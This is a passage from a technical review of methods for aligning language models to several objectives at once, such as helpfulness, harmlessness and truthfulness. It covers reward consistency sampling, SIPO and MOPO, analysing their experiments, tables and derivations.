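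| None (safety-trained model) | 90.38 | | 35.90 | |
| All | 56.53 | −33.85 | 72.29 | +36.39 |
| Inconsistent only | 43.12 | −47.26 | 74.12 | +38.22 |
| Consistent only | 90.96 | +0.58 | 43.35 | +7.45 |

The filter kept harmlessness from falling but didn't meaningfully raise it, since the 0.58-point rise is only three of AdvBench's 520 harmful requests. It also removed about four-fifths of the helpfulness gain. With a win rate of 43.35%, the model still loses to Llama-3-SFT more often than it wins, so consistent pairs recovered only part of the helpfulness that safety training had removed.

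The subsets may have had very different sizes, which Xu and colleagues don't report. They also didn't train on a random subset as large as the consistent one. The sizes can't be reliably inferred from the 40% figure, because the experiment probably used UltraFeedback, for which they report no rate of inconsistency. An appendix names HelpSteer2 as the helpfulness dataset, but the results for training on all pairs are identical to those in the main comparison for UltraFeedback, not to the 71.24 and 60.24 given there for HelpSteer2.

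Having less data can't easily explain the whole loss of helpfulness, because training on only the inconsistent pairs gave slightly more helpfulness than training on the full dataset. Xu and colleagues suggest that the filter discards information useful for helpfulness, which seems plausible. Safety training makes refusals more likely, so its implicit reward may be lower for full, compliant answers even to innocent requests, and such answers win on AlpacaEval. Using the safety-trained model as its own judge also complicates the harmlessness result. Every consistent pair favours a response that safety training had already promoted, so some of the protection may come from repeating that training. Filtering with an independent safety scorer would help to separate these explanations.

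### Sampling more responses before filtering

Reward Consistency Sampling (RCS) is meant to recover the lost helpfulness by looking for consistent pairs among new responses. For each prompt in the current objective's dataset, it works as follows:

1. Sample eight new responses and add the two from the original pair, which gives ten candidates.
2. Score every candidate on the current objective and on each objective from earlier training. By default, the scores are implicit rewards from models trained with DPO on one objective each, and these models can also supply the new responses.
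3. Keep the pairs in which one response scores strictly higher on every objective.
4. Of these, train on the pair with the widest gap on the current objective.

Ten candidates make 45 pairs. If the scores were independent, an average of 22.5 pairs would be consistent across two objectives and 11.25 across three. In actual training sets of about 10,000 prompts, every prompt had at least one consistent pair with two objectives, and all but 30 did with three. RCS therefore keeps almost every prompt, which filtering the original pairs can't do. For the few prompts without a consistent pair, a developer could sample again or write a response that beats both members of a conflicting pair.

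The last step gives the current objective priority. Four of the pairs among the five candidates are consistent. If the current objective is helpfulness, RCS picks B over E, with a gap of five points. If it is harmlessness, RCS picks C over E, with a gap of six. The consistency condition treats both objectives alike, but the choice of pair depends on which objective the developer trains last. Small errors in the scores can also change the choice.

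### Results with two objectives

Xu and colleagues tested RCS on the same Llama-3-SFT model with two helpfulness datasets and three training methods, DPO, MODPO and SPO. *SPO* (2024) proposes a sequential relative of MODPO in which each stage uses the previous stage's model as its reference. DPO and SPO start from the safety-trained model, while MODPO starts from Llama-3-SFT. Xu and colleagues compared RCS with the original helpfulness pairs, with a merged set of harmlessness and helpfulness pairs, and with a weighted-sum rule that takes the candidate with the highest average reward as chosen and the lowest as rejected. Each cell gives the harmless rate followed by the helpful win rate.

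| Training method | Helpfulness data | Original pairs | Merged data | Weighted sum | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | UltraFeedback | 56.53 / 72.29 | 76.53 / 63.72 | 74.57 / 66.88 | 84.42 / 71.13 |
| DPO | HelpSteer2 | 71.24 / 60.24 | 83.26 / 52.09 | 80.76 / 55.40 | 84.15 / 62.85 |
| MODPO | UltraFeedback | 42.50 / 79.00 | 69.42 / 75.03 | 46.15 / 77.89 | 65.00 / 81.42 |
| MODPO | HelpSteer2 | 48.46 / 67.95 | 66.15 / 58.01 | 56.34 / 66.08 | 62.50 / 74.40 |
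| SPO | UltraFeedback | 62.69 / 66.08 | 80.42 / 51.06 | 77.50 / 63.35 | 88.07 / 69.19 |
| SPO | HelpSteer2 | 71.15 / 61.24 | 81.73 / 52.54 | 82.23 / 58.26 | 84.19 / 63.50 |

RCS beats the original pairs on both measures in five of the six settings. The exception is DPO on UltraFeedback, where helpfulness drops by about one point and harmlessness rises by 28. Sampling thus recovers nearly all the helpfulness that filtering lost, although harmlessness is about six points below the safety-trained model's 90.38.

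The average improvement of 13.37% claimed in the abstract comes from this setting alone. The average is over the two measures, whose mean rises by 13.37 percentage points, from 64.41 with the original pairs to 77.78 with RCS. Across all six settings, the gain over the original pairs ranges from 7.65 to 14.24 points, with a mean of 10.95. The gain over the best alternative in each setting ranges from 0.98 to 8.20 points.

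Some of the gain over the original pairs may come from a lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller. The rate was $10^{-4}$ for the original pairs, but for the RCS pairs it was five times lower on UltraFeedback and ten times lower on HelpSteer2. Smaller updates would normally preserve more of the earlier safety training, and Xu and colleagues report no run on the original pairs at the lower rate. The responses also differ, since most RCS candidates come from the models rather than the original dataset.

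In the MODPO rows, a small margin does little to protect harmlessness. MODPO trained on the original UltraFeedback pairs has a harmless rate of 42.50, below the 46.73 of Llama-3-SFT before any preference training. Harmlessness had a weight of only 0.1, so conflicting pairs probably still had most of their effect on training. Choosing consistent pairs raised the rate to 65.00 with the same loss. Merging the datasets raised it to 69.42 but reduced helpfulness.

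### Consistency against a weighted sum

RCS scores higher than the weighted sum on both measures in all six settings, though a few of the leads are small. On HelpSteer2, its harmlessness lead is 3.4 points with DPO and 2.0 with SPO, which sampling error on 520 prompts could explain. Sampling error is less likely to explain the helpfulness leads, most of which are between five and nine points. A win rate near 65% has a standard error of about 1.7 points on 805 questions, the number that *SPO* uses for its own helpfulness test. Xu and colleagues tested only one base model and report no repeated runs, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

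RCS and the weighted sum differ in both their ordering and their extraction rule. RCS selects the pair with the widest gap in helpfulness, while the weighted sum selects the pair with the widest gap in the average. Xu and colleagues removed one part of RCS at a time in an ablation on HelpSteer2 with DPO, which helps separate the effects of these two differences.

| How the pair is selected | Harmless rate (%) | Helpful win rate (%) |
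|---|---|---|
| Widest helpfulness gap, consistent or not | 70.00 | 69.56 |
| Highest against lowest average reward | 80.76 | 55.40 |
| Random consistent pair | 86.73 | 55.04 |
| Widest helpfulness gap among consistent pairs (RCS) | 84.15 | 62.85 |

Adding the consistency condition while keeping the same extraction rule raises harmlessness by 14.15 points and lowers helpfulness by 6.71. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that agreement between rewards affects the trained model. Neither model dominates the other. The RCS model has the higher average, but a developer who gives helpfulness more than 68% of the weight would prefer the model trained without the condition.

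Choosing the widest helpfulness gap without requiring the rewards to agree is equivalent to using a weighted sum with all the weight on helpfulness. The table therefore compares RCS with two weighted sums, this one and one with equal weights. RCS beats the equal-weight sum on both measures and lies above the straight line between the two sums' results. A helpfulness weight between 0.5 and 1 could also give a result above that line, but Xu and colleagues didn't test one.

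Equal weights may also not have given the two implicit rewards equal influence. Xu and colleagues describe a linear combination of the rewards and mention no standardisation, so the reward with the larger scale may have counted for more. In the earlier example with harmlessness scores ten times larger, the equal-weight sum would pair C with A, on which the rewards disagree, while RCS for helpfulness would still pick B over E. The result is stronger evidence for RCS over this weighted sum than for dominance over weighted sums in general.

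The choice of scorer seems to matter less for RCS itself. RCS also improved both measures with ArmoRM, a separately trained reward model that scores several qualities, and helpfulness tended to be higher than with implicit rewards.

### Adding truthfulness

In the three-objective experiments, Xu and colleagues added a final stage of DPO for truthfulness, which they measured with the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. When they used the same selection rule in both the helpfulness and truthfulness stages, RCS ended with a harmless rate of 86.34 on UltraFeedback, compared with 80.57 for the weighted sum and 52.69 for the original pairs. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 85.57, 75.57 and 51.92. RCS also beat the weighted sum on helpfulness and truthfulness on both datasets. Its truthfulness scores nearly matched those from the original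 pairs (67.04 against 67.03 on UltraFeedback and 66.34 against 66.50 on HelpSteer2), so its advantage over the original pairs was in preserving the qualities trained in earlier stages.

Using RCS only in the last stage helped much less. A model trained on the original harmlessness and helpfulness pairs, and then on RCS pairs for truthfulness, reached a harmless rate of only 62.11 on UltraFeedback. The consistent pairs limited further damage at this stage but didn't restore the safety the model had lost by training on conflicting helpfulness pairs.

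Developers can also require agreement on only some of the objectives. In the same UltraFeedback setting, Xu and colleagues dropped helpfulness and required only the truthfulness and harmlessness rewards to agree on each pair. The harmless rate rose from 62.11 to 72.30, the helpful win rate fell from 76.14 to 72.90, and truthfulness barely changed. Although RCS has no numerical weights, the choice of which objectives must agree still shifts the balance between objectives.

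## Generating responses better than both members of a conflicting pair: SIPO

Reward Consistency Sampling searches a batch of responses for a pair on which the rewards agree, and it can drop the original conflicting pair. Li and colleagues keep the conflicting pair and generate a third response that beats both responses in it on every criterion. Their method, SIPO (self-improvement towards Pareto optimality), then trains the model to prefer the new response to each of the originals. This is a demanding standard. Among the five candidates, A scores 9 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, while D scores 5 on each. A response that beats both A and D needs more than 9 for helpfulness and more than 5 for harmlessness, so B, which scores 6 on each, would not qualify.

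### Varying the share of conflicting pairs

Before building the method, Li and colleagues tested whether conflicting pairs do any harm. They drew training sets of equal size in which 0, 30, 60 or 90% of the pairs conflicted, and trained one model per weight setting on each set. The pairs came from BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, from which they used correctness and verbosity.

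The experiments used two methods, MODPO and DPO soups, to train Alpaca-7B. DPO soups trains a separate model on each criterion's labels, then averages the models' parameters according to the preference weights. The BeaverTails test of DPO soups was repeated on a second base model, LLaMA-2-7B.

The Pareto front of trained models fell for both methods and both datasets as the share of conflicting pairs rose. With DPO soups and 90% conflict, the front came close to the scores of the model before preference training. It fell further for helpfulness and harmlessness than for correctness and verbosity. LLaMA-2-7B scored higher than Alpaca-7B throughout but showed the same pattern.

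However, models trained on sets with less conflict covered a narrower range of trade-offs, so changing the weights changed the results less. Li and colleagues suspect that controlling the amount of conflict makes the data less varied. A simpler explanation for DPO soups is that when no pairs conflict, the two criteria have identical labels, so both models train on the same data and differ only through randomness in training. Averaging two nearly identical models gives much the same model whatever the weights.

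The experiment also can't show how much of the damage comes from the conflicting pairs themselves. The sets are equal in size, so the one with 90% conflict has only a tenth as many non-conflicting pairs as the one with no conflict. Training on that tenth alone would have shown whether adding the conflicting pairs makes the model worse or just does little to improve it. This matters to a developer deciding whether to discard them.

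### How often the criteria conflict

Li and colleagues also counted conflicts in the two datasets. The last column of the table below gives the rate expected if the criteria were independent and never tied.

| Dataset | Number of criteria | Conflicting pairs (%) | Expected if independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 2 | 53.83 | 50 |
| HelpSteer | 3 | 11.86 | 75 |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 15.89 | 87.5 |
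| HelpSteer | 5 | 17.94 | 93.75 |

In BeaverTails, the more helpful response is slightly more likely than not to be the more harmful one. Under the joint normal model used earlier, this corresponds to a correlation of about −0.12 between helpfulness and harmlessness. HelpSteer's criteria agree far more often than independent ones would, which makes sense because qualities such as helpfulness and correctness are closely related. Ties may also lower HelpSteer's conflict rates, depending on how Li and colleagues counted them. Going from three criteria to five raises the conflict rate by only six percentage points, so the rule that each new criterion halves the share of dominance pairs fits this dataset poorly.

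The HelpSteer data used to train SIPO probably has a much higher share of conflicting pairs than the table suggests. The training set has 970 pairs, and Li and colleagues applied their method to 582 conflicting ones, exactly 60%. In *SIPO*, the paper's code repository, zyttt-coder gives this set a name ending in "0.6", so Li and colleagues probably built it to have this share of conflicts. A developer using HelpSteer as published should therefore expect fewer pairs that SIPO can improve.

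### What a conflicting pair teaches

Li and colleagues explain the harm using DPO loss weighting, the simplest way to train on several sets of labels. This method minimises a weighted sum of the DPO losses for each criterion, $w_1 L_1 + w_2 L_2$. They state that the two losses are opposites on a conflicting pair, $L_1 = -L_2$. This can't be right, because a DPO loss is always positive.

Suppose that the first criterion favours response $a$ and the second favours $b$. Write $m = \beta[h(a) - h(b)]$ for the preference margin, which measures how far training has moved the model towards $a$. Then

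$$L_1 = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad L_2 = -\log \sigma(-m), \qquad L_2 - L_1 = m$$

The slopes of the two losses are

$$\frac{dL_1}{dm} = -\sigma(-m), \qquad \frac{dL_2}{dm} = \sigma(m)$$

These always have opposite signs, so the gradients do point in opposite directions. They have the same size only when $m = 0$, as at the start of training. As the model moves towards $a$, the pull from the first loss weakens and the pull from the second grows. With weights that add up to 1, the slope of the combined loss is

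$$w_2\,\sigma(m) - w_1\,\sigma(-m) = \sigma(m) - w_1$$

The slope is zero when $\sigma(m) = w_1$, which gives

$$m^* = \log\frac{w_1}{w_2}$$

The combined loss is convex in $m$, so this is its minimum. Equal weights give a target margin of 0, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.41, and weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 1.39. In the last case, the first update pushes towards $a$ at 60% of the usual strength, and the push shrinks to zero as the margin reaches 1.39.

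The model can therefore learn a trade-off from a conflicting pair. In the Bradley–Terry model behind DPO, a margin of 1.39 means that $a$ is preferred with probability 0.8, so the pair has the same effect as a pair on which 80% of annotators chose $a$. The model can't learn a trade-off from a pair on which the criteria agree, because both criteria give it the same loss. The weights then drop out of the sum, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. If no pairs conflict, DPO loss weighting has the same objective for every setting of the weights.

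A conflicting pair teaches only a crude trade-off, because the target margin, like the first update, depends on the weights and not on the scores. With equal weights, the pair can also interfere with other training. The target is then the reference model's balance between the two responses, so training on the pair counteracts any shift in that balance that other pairs cause through shared parameters. If 90% of the pairs have this effect, the model should stay near its starting point. Li and colleagues observed this with DPO soups, where merging probably has a similar effect because training on opposite labels moves the parameters in roughly opposite directions.

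*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* addresses the same problem by keeping the pairs and changing how their gradients combine. Chen and colleagues argue that a weighted loss can miss updates that would improve every objective. No such update exists for a single conflicting pair, because anything that lowers one loss raises the other. One may exist for a batch, where an update can combine progress on several pairs.

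### From sampling to new pairs

SIPO first trains one model for each criterion, using ordinary DPO on the original data, including the conflicting pairs. It then uses these models to generate responses for a subset of the prompts with conflicting pairs. It samples these responses with multi-objective decoding (MOD), which runs all the models together and takes a weighted combination of their scores for each possible next token. Varying the weights gives responses to the same prompt that make different trade-offs between the criteria.

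Next, a model reviews each sampled response. For BeaverTails, the model is given two worked examples and asked for three short suggestions that would make the response safer and more helpful. Li and colleagues found that models trained on different criteria wrote similar reviews, so they used only one model per dataset, the one trained for harmlessness or correctness. The response is then rewritten based on the review, using the same decoding weights as before.

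One of the paper's examples suggests these revisions can be slight. The question is what the United States should do to prevent people on welfare from having children. The first response recommends family support, tax credits for delaying parenthood and better access to contraception. The review advises against suggesting that the government restrict reproductive choices. The rewritten response adds an opening sentence about people's right to make those choices, then repeats the first response almost word for word, including the stated aim of preventing people on welfare from having children.

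The filtering step considers the sampled and rewritten responses together. A response qualifies only if it dominates both originals, meaning that it scores higher than both under every reward used in the filter. If several qualify, SIPO takes the one with the highest average reward.

Those rewards come from six models: two trained on single criteria, and four made by averaging those two models' parameters with intermediate weights. If the merged models' rewards were exact weighted sums of the first two models' rewards, they would add nothing to the filter, because a response that wins on both criteria wins under every set of non-negative weights. Averaging parameters doesn't produce exact weighted sums, but the difference seems small. When Li and colleagues filtered with only the two single-criterion models, the average helpfulness of the selected BeaverTails responses was 3.38 instead of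 3.36, and harmlessness changed by about half a point.

Each selected response $c$ gives two new pairs, $c$ over $a$ and $c$ over $b$. SIPO continues training every single-criterion model from the first round on these same pairs, and adds a term to the DPO loss that rewards a higher probability for $c$. Li and colleagues include this term to prevent forgetting. It should also guard against likelihood displacement, since the loss no longer depends only on the gap between the two responses. The weights can select a trade-off because the models differ. Since the second round gives both models the same labels, these differences must come mainly from the first round of training on conflicting data.

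### Estimating the rewards

A DPO-trained model's implicit reward for a response is $\beta\,h(y)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Li and colleagues print a different formula for criterion $i$:

$$\hat{r}_i(x, y) = \beta \log \pi_{\theta_i}(y \mid x) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. But the formula omits the reference model's probability, which doesn't cancel. In terms of $h$, the printed reward equals

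$$\beta\,h_i(y) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The middle term is the same for every criterion, so a response that has a high probability under the reference model gets the same bonus on all of them. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Li and colleagues use, a log-probability 50 higher adds 5 to every reward. If used as printed, the formula would make the criteria seem to agree more than they do. It would also favour short responses, and probably the model's own samples over the originals.

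The omission may be only a slip in the notation, since the DPO loss in the same paper also lacks its logarithms and has the wrong sign on the term that should reward a higher probability for $c$. The selected HelpSteer responses were also more verbose than the originals, which a bonus for short responses would not produce. The filtering scripts load the fine-tuned starting model, which the correct formula requires, but they would need it under either formula because the trained models are stored as small sets of extra parameters that can't run without it.

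Independent reward models check the filter more directly. On BeaverTails, they rated the selected responses at −0.4 for harmlessness on average, compared with −11.5 for the originals labelled more harmless. For helpfulness, the selected responses averaged 3.4, about 0.4 below the originals labelled more helpful. The filter was supposed to accept only responses that beat both originals on helpfulness, so it must have accepted some that don't, at least by these models' scores. On HelpSteer, the selected responses were better on both criteria, by 6% for correctness and 27% for verbosity.

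### Results on BeaverTails and HelpSteer

Li and colleagues used LLaMA-2-7B for their main tests and scored the answers with public reward models. SIPO still uses MOD to generate answers after training, so the fairest comparison is with MOD applied to the first-round models. The table gives the helpfulness score followed by the harmlessness score on 500 BeaverTails questions, in the reward models' own units.

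| Weight on helpfulness | MOD | SIPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9.02 / −11.40 | 8.97 / −10.77 | −0.04 / +0.63 |
| 0.8 | 7.60 / −7.47 | 6.74 / −4.47 | −0.86 / +3.01 |
| 0.6 | 5.82 / −3.57 | 5.84 / 5.13 | +0.02 / +8.71 |
| 0.4 | 3.80 / 4.83 | 6.04 / 9.64 | +2.24 / +4.80 |
| 0.2 | 1.15 / 10.72 | 5.94 / 11.87 | +4.79 / +1.15 |
| 0.0 | −1.41 / 12.16 | 4.82 / 12.09 | +6.22 / −0.06 |

The last column averages 2.1 for helpfulness and 3.0 for harmlessness, which are the gains Li and colleagues report in their introduction. These gains vary widely across weights. SIPO beats MOD on both criteria at the three weights from 0.2 to 0.6. At 0.8, it is somewhat less helpful but more harmless, and at the two extremes it gains on one criterion and loses slightly on the other. Nearly all of the gain in helpfulness comes from settings that favour harmlessness. When all the weight is on harmlessness,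 SIPO makes a safe but unhelpful model much more helpful and only slightly less safe.

The weights still don't control the trade-off smoothly. Changing the weight from 0.4 to 0.6, which should make SIPO's model more helpful, instead makes it slightly less helpful and considerably less harmless.

On HelpSteer, most of SIPO's advantage over MODPO comes from the decoding method. Across the four intermediate weights, switching from MODPO to MOD raises correctness by 0.23 and verbosity by 0.31 on average, and SIPO adds another 0.03 and 0.06. Li and colleagues suggest that SIPO helps more on BeaverTails because more of its pairs conflict. The counts of training pairs don't support this if 60% of the HelpSteer pairs do conflict, because the share in BeaverTails is slightly lower. The nature of the conflicts may matter more than their number, or the much smaller HelpSteer dataset may limit how much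 the model can learn in the second round.

### Which parts of the method matter

Removing either revision or filtering lowered the Pareto front on both datasets, and removing filtering lowered it more. To test the method without the filter, Li and colleagues selected the same number of revised responses at random, so the amount of data can't explain the drop. On HelpSteer, the unfiltered version fell below MOD at some weights. The filter therefore helps, even though it lets some unqualified responses through.

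They also varied the pairs used in the second round. Training again on the original conflicting labels gave the worst results and, on HelpSteer, did worse than no second round. Adding those labels to pairs that put $c$ above the preferred original was also worse than SIPO. Using only the pairs that put $c$ above the preferred original worked about as well as SIPO on BeaverTails but less well on HelpSteer.

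In another test, Li and colleagues applied SIPO to pairs whose labels already agreed. It did no better than MOD and sometimes did worse. The main results therefore seem unlikely to come from a generic benefit of training on self-generated responses.

None of these tests shows that the new response has to win on every criterion. Li and colleagues describe an alternative they didn't try, which is to generate one response that beats $a$ on the first criterion and another that beats $b$ on the second. The model would have a better example to learn from for each criterion, and neither response would have to be better overall. They expect this to work less well, but only a direct comparison would separate the effect of dominance from the effect of better responses.

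Smaller tests also favour SIPO. A version without revision beat all the baselines on BeaverTails with Alpaca-7B. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 400 sampled responses, adding SIPO to DPO soups improved both criteria at four of six weights. Another test scored helpfulness, harmlessness and humour on 100 questions. Li and colleagues count 14 of its 18 scores as higher than MOD's, but one of the 14 is a tie at the printed precision, and no score rose by more than 0.13.

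### Yield and cost

Li and colleagues ran the generation steps on 2,500 conflicting pairs from BeaverTails and found a qualifying response for 2,102 of them, or 84%. On HelpSteer, they found one for 369 of 582, or 63%. If new responses were only as good as the originals and the two criteria were independent, a new response would beat both originals on both criteria one time in nine, and at least one of eight would do so for about 46% of prompts. The observed rates could be higher because the new responses were better, because the criteria agree more than independent ones would, or because the estimated rewards contain errors.

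SIPO probably resolves the mildest conflicts and filters out the hardest. If one original response is excellent on helpfulness and the other on harmlessness, few responses can beat both, whereas two mediocre originals are easy to improve on. Even so, a second round on BeaverTails raised the average helpfulness of the selected responses from 3.4 to 6.3 and generally improved the trained models.

On BeaverTails, SIPO with MOD took 81 GPU hours for six weight settings, compared with 30 for MODPO. Sampling and rewriting with MOD took 64 of the 81 hours. A version that uses DPO soups instead took 29 hours, and Li and colleagues report that it still outperformed MODPO. It also needs less compute to generate text after training, because soups merge the models into one, while MOD runs a separate model for each criterion.

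## Training on agreed pairs when the best trade-offs are known: the MOPO test

Li and colleagues could only compare trained models with one another, because nobody knows the best trade-offs a language model could reach on BeaverTails or HelpSteer. In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) built a small artificial problem whose true Pareto front can be calculated. They report that DPO misses large parts of the front both when trained on pairs where two objectives agree and when trained on pairs labelled by a weighted sum. They use this result to argue for their own method, MOPO, which keeps the conflicting pairs and sets minimum levels for some objectives.

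### Two pairs of rewards and four datasets

In the artificial problem, a prompt is a number $x$ between 0 and 1, and a response is a number $y$ in the same range. Two reward functions score each response, and the problem has two versions.

| Version | First reward, $r_1$ | Second reward, $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | $e^x + \sqrt{y} - y$ | $-\sin x - y^2$ |
| B | $(x+y)^2$ | $\log\big((1+x)/(1+y)\big)$ |

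In version A, $r_1$ peaks at $y = 0.25$, while $r_2$ falls steadily as $y$ grows. The response 0.25 therefore dominates every larger one, and the non-dominated responses are those from 0 to 0.25. In version B, $r_1$ rises with $y$ and $r_2$ falls, so the two rewards rank every pair in opposite orders and every response is non-dominated.

Agnihotri and colleagues draw prompts and pairs of responses at random, then draw labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))$. This gives four datasets:

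- $D_1$, labelled by $r_1$ alone
- $D_2$, labelled by $r_2$ alone
- $D_J$, the joint dataset, which keeps a pair only if the labels drawn from $r_1$ and $r_2$ coincide
- $D_C$, the combined dataset, labelled by $w r_1 + (1-w) r_2$ for some weight $w$

DPO on $D_1$ or $D_2$ produces a policy that ignores the other objective. The policies trained on $D_J$ and $D_C$ also miss much of the front. According to the paper, this is because $D_J$ discards every pair showing a real trade-off, which leaves a sparse and biased signal, and $D_C$ ties the policy to one combination of the rewards.

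A fifth policy picks the response with the highest $r_1$ among those whose $r_2$ is at least a threshold $b$, and it comes close to the front. It uses the reward functions directly, whereas DPO has only noisy labels, so the policy's advantage doesn't come from the constraint alone.

### Why agreed labels differ from dominance pairs

Because its labels are random, the joint dataset $D_J$ can include pairs in which neither response dominates the other. Version B has no dominance pairs, so every pair in its $D_J$ is there because of label noise. For the prompt 0.5, for example, response 1 leads response 0 by 2 on $r_1$ and trails by 0.69 on $r_2$. Independent labels for the two rewards would still agree 37% of the time, and 79% of those agreements would favour response 1.

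The general case has a simple form. If $y$ leads $y'$ by $\Delta_1$ on the first reward and $\Delta_2$ on the second, and the labels are independent, then

$$P(y \text{ chosen} \mid \text{labels agree}) = \frac{\sigma(\Delta_1)\,\sigma(\Delta_2)}{\sigma(\Delta_1)\,\sigma(\Delta_2) + \sigma(-\Delta_1)\,\sigma(-\Delta_2)} = \sigma(\Delta_1 + \Delta_2)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model for $r_1 + r_2$. Keeping only agreed labels therefore has the same effect as labelling by an equal-weight sum with both rewards doubled, which makes the labels less noisy. The mix of pairs is different, but with enough data and a flexible network this doesn't change which policy is best. Similarly, a developer who collects one noisy human label per criterion and keeps the pairs where the labels agree may be using an exchange rate between the criteria without having chosen one.

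Filtering by the actual scores would give different data. In version A, dominance would keep five pairs in six and always prefer the smaller $y$. The response 0.25, which is the best for $r_1$ alone, would win all its pairs and appear in more of them than any other non-dominated response, so the first updates would favour it most. The labels in $D_J$ instead favour about 0.15. They are also very noisy, because $r_1$ never differs by more than 0.25 between two responses, so its label is correct at most 56% of the time. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about dominance applied to scores.

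### One policy or a whole front

When the labels follow a reward $r$, DPO's best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Each dataset gives one reward, so it gives one policy with one pair of average scores. The table shows the response that each dataset favours most, calculated from the reward functions. A trained policy would spread its probability around these values.

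| Dataset | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| $D_1$ | 0.25 | 1 |
| $D_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| $D_J$ | 0.15 | 1 |
| $D_C$, $w = 0.2$ | 0.09 | 0, or 1 for prompts above 0.89 |
| $D_C$, $w = 0.5$ | 0.15 | 1 |
| $D_C$, $w = 0.8$ | 0.21 | 1 |

In version A, the combined score misses part of the front because only one policy was trained. Repeating the run with other weights moves the favoured response all the way from 0 to 0.25. For the joint dataset, the pairs are also a cause, because there is no weight to change and another run would favour the same response. This explanation fits Li and colleagues' finding that models trained with less conflict covered a narrower range of trade-offs.

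In version B, changing the weight isn't enough either, because every weighted sum peaks at 0 or 1. This is the non-convex case discussed earlier. A threshold can select the responses in between. For example, requiring $r_2 \ge 0$ gives $y = x$. But each threshold also gives only one policy, so a fair comparison would use many thresholds and many weights.

A single model can cover many trade-offs. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, train one policy that takes the desired weights as part of the prompt, and report that it can adapt to new combinations of weights after training. Ren, Xiao and colleagues also condition the model on the weights in their method, COS-DPO, and map the Pareto front in one training run. Both methods need pairs whose labels or losses change with the weights, so dominance pairs alone would not be enough.

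### Minimum levels instead of weights

MOPO selects one objective as primary and sets floors for the others. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that response $y$ beats a response from the policy that produced the data, judged on the primary objective, and let $q_k(y)$ be the same probability for secondary objective $k$. For each prompt, MOPO solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[p(y)] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[q_k(y)] \ge b_k \ \text{for every } k$$

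The middle term is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and $b_k$ is the floor for objective $k$. The problem has a closed-form solution for the ratio between the new policy's probability and the reference model's:

$$\rho_\lambda(y) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\Big[p(y) + \sum_k \lambda_k\, q_k(y)\Big] - 1\Big)$$

Each multiplier $\lambda_k$ rises when its objective is below the floor and falls when the objective is above it, but never below zero. The formula contains a weighted sum of win probabilities, so MOPO still uses an exchange rate between objectives. The developer sets the floor, and the algorithm finds the weights that meet it.

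Suppose a developer choosing among the five candidates from the first section wants the highest average helpfulness with average harmlessness of at least 5, and there is no penalty for leaving the reference model. The best policy gives B three-quarters of the time and A one-quarter, for an average helpfulness of 6.75. The multiplier is 3/4, which corresponds to a helpfulness weight of 4/7, the point at which A and B tie. All mixtures of A and B have the same weighted sum at that weight, and the harmlessness floor determines which mixture is best. The floor applies only to the average, so a quarter of users would still receive A.

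Floors can also express a preference for a middle value, which was a problem for both dominance and weighted sums of raw measures. In one experiment, Agnihotri and colleagues set a minimum and a maximum response length. These objectives conflict on every pair of responses with different lengths, so there would be no agreed pairs. MOPO brought the average length into the required range in every case they tested.

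For language models, MOPO alternates between updating the multipliers and training the policy to imitate responses from the data, giving more weight to those with high ratios. It uses a deliberately low estimate of each secondary win probability, because an overestimate could let the policy fall below its floor. Every 500 steps, it replaces the reference model with a recent policy and sets each floor to 99.95% of that policy's level. Over 10,000 steps, this lets each secondary objective decline by about 1% in total if the estimates are accurate. MOPO therefore applies something close to dominance to whole policies, improving the primary objective while the others stay almost level.

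The printed formula can't be used without rescaling. Probability ratios must average 1 over the reference model's responses, but with the paper's $\tau$ of 0.08, a win probability of 0.5 and a multiplier of zero, the formula gives about 190. Ratios that large would satisfy any floor, so the multipliers would stay at zero and the secondary objectives would have no effect. The paper mentions rescaling only as a final step for small problems. The reported gains on secondary objectives suggest that the code differs from the printed formula.

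### Results on language models

Agnihotri and colleagues then compared MOPO with other methods on five language models. These included DPO trained on pairs in which two reward models prefer the same response, and MODPO, which they treat as the language-model counterpart of the weighted-sum dataset. The two tasks were answering assistant questions and summarising Reddit posts, each tested with two pairs of rewards. The table gives the normalised helpfulness score followed by the harmlessness score, averaged over five runs.

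| Model | MODPO | DPO on agreed pairs | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 0.21 / 0.20 | 0.22 / 0.19 | 0.29 / 0.26 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 0.35 / 0.33 | 0.28 / 0.26 | 0.43 / 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32 / 0.33 | 0.31 / 0.30 | 0.48 / 0.46 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.41 / 0.39 | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.45 / 0.47 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.35 / 0.33 | 0.34 / 0.38 | 0.53 / 0.51 |

MOPO scores higher than both of these methods on both rewards in all 20 combinations of model and reward pair. It scores higher than PARM, a method that adjusts the model's output to the user's weights, on both rewards in 14 of the 20.

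MODPO dominates DPO trained on agreed pairs in 12 of the 20 combinations and is dominated by it in three, all with phi-1.5, the smallest model. In the other five, three of them with Zephyr, each method leads on one reward. Many of these differences are within one standard deviation. The paper also reports MODPO's best result across several weight settings, which favors MODPO because training on agreed pairs has no weights to vary. This test filters existing pairs rather than sampling new ones, so it is closest to Xu and colleagues' filtering experiment, in which training on the consistent pairs lost most of the helpfulness gain.

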